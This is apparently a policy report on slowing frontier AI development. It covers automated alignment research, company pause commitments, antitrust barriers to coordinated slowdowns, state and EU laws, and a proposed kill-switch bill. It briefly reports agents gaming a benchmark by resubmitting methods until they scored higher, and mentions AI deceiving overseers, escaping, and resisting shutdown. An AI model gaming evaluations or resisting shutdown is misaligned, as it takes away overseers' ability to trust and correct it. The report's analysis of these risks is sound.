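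Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their ideas after each test and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck.

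In a second experiment, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. Sonnet took about 60 hours. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is close to how developers hope to use a year of lead late in AI development, with each generation of models helping to make the next one safer. OpenAI has said it will need AIs to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment.

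Researchers already knew how to measure success on these problems. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where nobody can score an answer automatically. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The monitor caught these attempts, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide them.

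AI does worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models did little better than chance, including some that were among the best at other work.

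Results on other kinds of research judgment are mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem and measured how well they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched a human expert's score with less than half the computing power, though the uncertainty was wide. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people published later. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success.

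For now, AI seems much better at answering a well-defined research question than at choosing one. A year of lead might therefore be worth five or more ordinary years of research on problems where progress can already be measured, but perhaps only a little more than one on problems that still need a new idea. The same agents also speed up capability research, where success is usually easier to measure, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each test for them would take far longer than half an hour.

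### Leaving safety work until the end

Byrnes agrees that some safety work has to wait until the final stage before AGI, which he calls the endgame. For example, nobody can check AGI's code for bugs before the code exists. But he sees no reason to bring the endgame closer, since it will come anyway. Hurrying toward it is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for several years and then wake up to do the same endgame work. They would do better to spend those years on the problems they can already study.

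He also objects that late researchers will have better information but very little time, because someone less careful may deploy AGI first if they don't finish soon. They can't make up for this by hiring a hundred times as many people, because some work has to happen in order. Developing new concepts can take years, and persuading other experts to accept them can take years more. New tools need building and testing, and new staff need training. Early safety research can also influence which kind of AI people build, whereas late research may reveal that the whole design is wrong when there is no time to start again.

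Researchers might also see a nearly finished AGI deceive people and still not know how to stop it, or they might accidentally train it to deceive them more skillfully.

Using AI agents as researchers weakens part of this objection. A company can run thousands of copies of a trained agent around the clock, without spending years training each one. The agents might do years of conceptual work in weeks if they were good enough at it, though the results on research judgment suggest they aren't yet. They can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month, or get governments and skeptical experts to change their minds much faster.

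One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that an earlier endgame might be safer because it would involve fewer companies that care little about safety. If three companies have the best models and one of them works mainly on safety, about a third of all automated research might go to safety. If two more large companies and three start-ups catch up in the next two years and care little about safety, the share falls to an eighth. This argument holds only if the careful company devotes its AI to safety. If its priorities were anything like Shavit's estimate for OpenAI, the share would be tiny in both cases.

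### What delay costs

If AGI could save lives, delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Pachocki hopes that aligned AI will develop new therapies and bring "broad material abundance". OpenAI said in a 2023 statement that the benefits were so great that stopping AGI forever would be neither possible nor desirable. This is more an objection to a permanent ban than to a delay of a year or two.

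About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AGI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% might think a delay could easily achieve either reduction, but both are impossible if the total risk is only one in 10,000. This rough calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a year's wait, and everything AGI might do besides saving lives.

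The other risk of pausing is that less careful developers might take the lead. Bessent argues that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. With an average lead of seven months, the United States would stay in front if every American company paused for a few weeks, but it might not if they paused for a year, unless China joined them. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start. A single company has a much smaller lead, and a rival could pass it within weeks. That rival may be at least as careful, in which case the company would lose sales with little harm to the public.

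Pachocki considers defense the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Powerful AI can help people secure computer networks before others use similar AI to attack them. Epoch AI found that in early 2026, models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so defenders have roughly that long to use a new model before attackers can get something comparable. If the leading companies stopped and the others did not, defenders would lose that advantage within months. But companies can also help defenders get more out of each lead by giving them early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Pachocki himself warned that the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

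## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that fears losing its lead can offer to slow down if its rivals do the same. The company gives up nothing until they accept, so the offer is easy to make, and outsiders struggle to judge how seriously to take it.

### What makes a promise credible

A company can promise restraint in three ways:

- With an unconditional promise, it undertakes to hold a model back until the model passes certain tests, whatever anyone else does.
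- With a conditional commitment, it undertakes to hold back if its rivals meet a stated condition, such as holding back too.
- With a joint agreement, several companies make the same promise to one another, and each can complain if another breaks it.

In each case, outsiders have little reason to rely on the promise unless it has a clear trigger, someone outside the company can check whether it was kept, and the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A better check can make up for a smaller penalty. Suppose a company would earn $20 billion by secretly breaking off a pause, and outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing. The company would pay the penalty only half the time, so the penalty must exceed $40 billion to deter it. If outsiders would notice 90% of the time, a penalty above about $22 billion is enough.

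*Penalty needed = gain from breaking the promise ÷ chance of detection.*

If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their word. To prevent this, one of them has to stop first, or someone they both trust has to set a date for both to stop. A condition that every rival must meet also gets harder to satisfy as the number of rivals grows. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of meeting a safety standard, the chance that all four meet it is 41%.

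### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready. As late as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company said it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place.

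The promise had some effect. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology, and switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version. Eleven other companies eventually did so too, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

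Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the promise to pause, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument makes premise 3 part of company policy. Anthropic added that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

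Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced the change:

- Thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, so it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act.
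- One company might be unable to build the later safeguards. The research institute RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable government hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

The vague thresholds in Anthropic's old promise would be just as hard to apply in a joint agreement, because if a company's own staff can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, its rivals can't either.

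### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but defenses against theft by the most capable governments are mostly a recommendation. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

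| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary | One careless competitor is enough to cancel it |
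| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Does not necessarily require a delay |

In the first scenario, Anthropic promises to use its lead to work on safety, as defenders of moving fast say a careful developer should. But neither promise to delay applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic is most likely to face that situation, because leads in AI have usually lasted weeks.

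Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress had doubled, probably because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to increase further. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is close to the threshold. Anthropic's own executives decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

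If Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is that competitors create most of the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the published risk assessment. The policy also allows the company to pause in situations that the appendix doesn't cover, and says the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic (2026) added the wording about its freedom to pause in version 3.1, after readers found version 3.0 unclear. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews, and version 3.4 revised the definition of a highly capable model. None of the updates restored the 2023 promise, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

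The upleveling commitment is a written form of what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes using this approach in recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

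In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore pulls its rivals into two races, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks that even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate and that a company in second place can set an example.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some critics complained that Anthropic had presented the promise to pause as binding and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

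The history only partly supports Karnofsky. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. This exception would not have covered ordinary competition. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024 to allow lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Someone who relied on the original policy therefore had good reason to think the promise was firmer than Anthropic now describes it.

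Anthropic, however, withdrew the promise before it had to carry out the most expensive parts, rather than passing a threshold and then refusing to pause. That is more honest than breaking the promise in secret, but the public gets little protection from a promise that a company can withdraw just before keeping it becomes expensive.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive after studying it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause at all. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the danger, even when that was untrue. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and publish regular risk reports. But they thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing its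 most powerful models.

They also noticed that the default had changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead. The two versions differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which the company expects to happen often. In those cases, the default is now to carry on with weaker safeguards instead of keeping strong ones.

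Anthropic has still shown restraint since dropping the promise. It paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, and on November 30 it announced a six-week delay to its next model to improve security. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic was a listed company by then, and its shares rose after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is evidence against premise 2 for short delays. But investors may have decided that six weeks of lost sales would cost less than another security failure, so their reaction is little guide to how they would respond to a year-long delay.

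### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, makes a more generous promise than any Anthropic has made. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The clause survived OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the situation that would trigger it no longer looks remote. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, and Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November 2026. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and whether it is safety-conscious enough. It could say no on either point indefinitely, and nobody outside the company can overrule it. OpenAI was still competing that autumn, when it released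 two new flagship models.

The other clause works in the opposite direction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

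The Charter would have OpenAI help a careful rival, while the framework lets OpenAI become less careful if a rival is careless. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which is useful because it gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI sets these conditions itself and can change them, and it was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to three companies that month to try to hold them to such promises, but his letter had no legal force. It also showed how hard a promise is to enforce when the company itself judges whether the condition has been met, since each company could answer that its own had not. Amodei made a similar promise in his November essay. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only Anthropic can know when it believes that.

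### From a staff petition to talks between companies

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down. They argued that industry and governments might soon need to buy time, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

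The 1,171 signers included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The comments were personal, and the statement did not bind any company.

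In mid-September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump were obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. It also reported that OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until at least the following year while it continued its safety work.

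Karpf agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that the man proposing the slowdown ran the company that was winning. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position does help whoever is ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the terms, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

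### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se and consider no justification for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

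A company that delays a model on its own doesn't violate antitrust law, because it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. Several companies can also lawfully delay models at the same time if each decides independently. But if they agree to delay, a court could see an agreement to limit output. That might be illegal per se, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the sponsors of a proposed antitrust exemption.

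Arguing that the delay made people safer might not help. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to bid against each other on price argued that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and competitors may not decide otherwise. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes them cut corners.

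Conditional commitments are legally awkward because "we will slow down if you do" sounds like an offer. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance.

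Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and working together on safety doesn't necessarily mean they did.

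Lawyers disagree about how much existing antitrust law permits. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that it leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies that enforce the law. One said industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

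Part of the disagreement is about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing test results or methods for securing models is probably lawful already, and guidance could reassure company lawyers. An agreement to stop training is legally far riskier. Guidance can't prevent private lawsuits like the one in September, because consumers don't need the government's permission to sue.

### Two ways to exempt a slowdown

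In July 2026, two senators and two members of the House, from both parties, introduced a bill to permit some joint delays. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), it would work like this:

1. Two or more companies identify a risk that the bill covers. The list includes help with making weapons, AI that humans can no longer oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to such dangers.
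2. They send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and of what they plan to limit. They don't need approval.
3. They can then agree to delay training, testing or release, provided that reducing the risk is practically their only purpose.
4. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the delay if it is likely to increase the danger overall.

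Representative Bob Latta, one of the sponsors, also offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Google endorsed the standalone bill in a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026).

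The bill would make a joint delay legal, but a company could leave the agreement a week later without violating the bill. An exemption might still help indirectly with enforcement, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. Companies that can lawfully agree to a delay could also write enforceable penalties into the agreement. For example, each could deposit $20 billion and lose it if an inspector found a forbidden training run. But the bill would keep the notices secret from the public, so outsiders wouldn't know what the companies had promised.

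Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 could let rivals coordinate without a new statute. If the president finds a direct threat to national defense, the government can invite competitors to draw up a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must certify that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records, and the companies get a defense against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. The government used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

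Under section 708, officials would be present at the AI companies' discussions, whereas the July bill would only require the companies to send a notice. But Congress wrote the section for preparedness programs and for expanding supply, so the government would have to argue that holding back AI counts as preparedness. The president would also have to want a slowdown, since a company could not use section 708 to get around a government that opposes one.

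In the autumn of 2026 the government did oppose an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October, the administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of big business, also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

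### Checking a pause, and developers outside it

Even a legal agreement needs someone to check that companies are following it. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not what it is training, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after restarting most of the work. Companies also have to agree on what a pause covers. OpenAI's research as a whole sped up during its August pause. If an agreement limited only the largest training runs, a company could switch to many smaller ones.

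Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with access much like an employee's. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to this without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators could tell other companies that a pause was real without revealing how the models work. In the invented example, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% nearly halves the penalty needed. But evaluators depend on what the company shows them, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's most important evidence before publication.

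Computer chips could provide a more independent check. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yo Shavit proposed that the chips used for training store occasional snapshots of the model. Inspectors could later compare these with the developer's records to check whether the developer had trained the model it reported. Building this feature into enough chips would take years, so it is little help to companies that want to pause soon.

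Developers outside the agreement could use the pause to catch up. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety group, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI, any start-up or any Chinese company. Its director, Chris Meserole, has testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by four to six.

He blames part of the change on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This weakens the objection about outsiders, because a developer that depends on copying can't copy a model that nobody has released. If all the leading companies limited access to their next models, they might slow their Chinese competitors as well as themselves. But according to Just Security, access to a single comparable model could be enough for distillation, so one leading company that kept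 selling to everyone would undo much of the benefit.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Its American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all members had to adopt.

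For more than a decade, members largely reported on their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and that members then cleaned up more slowly than nonmembers. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by nonmembers. Joining improved a company's image whether or not it reduced its pollution, which made the program most attractive to companies with poor environmental records. The association later began to require outside certification.

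Nuclear operators did much better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other plants, regularly visited and graded every site. The institute presented the grades at a closed meeting of all the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face peers who knew its grade. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

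The political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes a case where this wasn't enough. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute, which had criticized the plant for years without success, then sent its criticisms of the managers to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns across the industry fell steeply during the 1980s, though stricter government regulation after Three Mile Island was probably part of the reason.

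| | Responsible Care, early years | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Mostly the members themselves | Inspectors from a shared institute | Mostly the developers, with some outside evaluators |
| Cost of falling short | Very little | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance, trouble with the regulator | Bad publicity and staff who leave |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, since most had local monopolies | Very strong |
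| What safety required | Spending on cleaner plants | Better operation, which also kept plants running | Sometimes giving up months of progress |

AI developers could copy the nuclear institute's inspections and private grades fairly easily. Like the utilities, they have reason to worry that one company's accident will hurt them all. The other conditions are harder to reproduce. A utility that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose its customers to a utility in the next state, and it never had to agree with anyone to produce less electricity. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator that could close a plant. Peach Bottom's managers kept their jobs through years of private criticism and lost them only after the regulator shut the plant down.

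## Laws and government agreements that cover every developer

The federal regulator could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because no one may run such a plant in the United States without a license, while anyone there with enough chips may train an AI model. Governments have begun to write rules for frontier developers, but most of these rules require companies to describe their precautions, and few could force a company to give up a model.

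A rule can change a company's choice by taking away the advantage a rival gets from cutting corners, or by making the company pay for harm that outsiders would otherwise bear. How well the rule works depends on which developers it covers, whether it ever requires them to give up a capability, who checks compliance, and how the penalty compares with the gain from breaking it.

### How large a penalty has to be

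The payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B can show the effect of a fine. If one company builds while its rival stops, it gains 5 and the rival loses 14. If both build, each loses 4.5.

Suppose a government fines any company that builds. A fine above 5 would make A stop if B stops, and a fine above 9.5 would make A stop even if B builds, because building would then cost A more than 14. Neither company would have to pay such a fine, and both would be better off than in the race.

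Winning the race was worth 10 in that table. If 10 stands for $100 billion, the fine has to exceed $95 billion to deter a breach, or $190 billion if the government catches only half of all breaches. Governments can avoid the need for such large fines by taking away the prize instead, as drug regulators do when they keep an untested drug off the market.

A rule that covers every developer also reduces risk more than one company's restraint does, as Gan found. But a developer that secretly broke the rule would still improve its odds of winning the race, so someone has to check that developers comply.

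### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

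SB 53 holds companies to policies they write themselves and sets no level of danger at which they must stop, so its strictness depends on the company. The law gave some force to the policy under which OpenAI paused work on Astra. But it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because a company may change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage vague policies, since they are harder to violate.

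New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law and has the same revenue threshold. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that contained a comparable prohibition, and a year later signed SB 53, which did not contain one. Both governors objected to a bill that could have made a company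 give up a model, then signed one that mainly required disclosure.

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the RAISE Act:

*$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%.*

A $1 million fine, California's maximum per violation, matters much less to the largest developers. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fines of this size may persuade a company to file its reports on time, especially since a violation would embarrass it, but they can do little to change a decision about a model worth billions. In the hypothetical launch where three more months of testing cost $20 billion, skipping the tests would save the company money unless it had to pay New York's $3 million fine more than 6,000 times.

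Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits are a better check than company reports alone because an auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own safety policy, which state officials might never learn from the reports. However, a company whose policy is weak can easily pass an audit against it.

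### What the European Union can order

The EU AI Act gives officials much more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

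Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer could therefore have to stop selling a profitable model in Europe even if its own policy allowed the release.

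The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times New York's maximum for a first violation. That is only a tenth of the $20 billion in the invented example, so losing European customers is probably the more serious threat.

Companies can show they comply with the law by following a code of practice. Its safety chapter commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the law.

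The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. They may not cover a model that an American developer uses only for its own research, even though such a model could escape or speed up the race. California at least requires a summary of the risks from internal use.

| Measure | Could it make a company hold back a model? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the company's own policy requires it | State officials, largely from company reports |
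| New York's RAISE Act | Only if the company's own policy requires it | A new state office, largely from company reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly through the company's own policy | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the European market | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors that the companies hire |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Yes, but only after certain incidents | The Department of Homeland Security |

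### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to do the same check, and have an independent committee of its board oversee everyone involved.

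The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They promised to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and said they would "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

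Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. The text says Congress might eventually make the measures law, but Gan notes that a law with the same four layers would still set no limit on speed.

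The White House can still pressure companies that ignore the accord. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government had already disrupted Anthropic on June 12, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

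The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The shutdown cost Anthropic more than any state fine is likely to. The order was also a poor substitute for a common rule, because Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their models.

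### A bill to shut dangerous systems down

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thinks the June order shows that the federal government needs a power designed for AI. He complained that officials had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". On July 23 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system.

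The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would have to maintain the ability to cut off users or shut the system down, and report incidents within 15 days. The department could issue an order if, outside a test, the system did any of the following:

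- It interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
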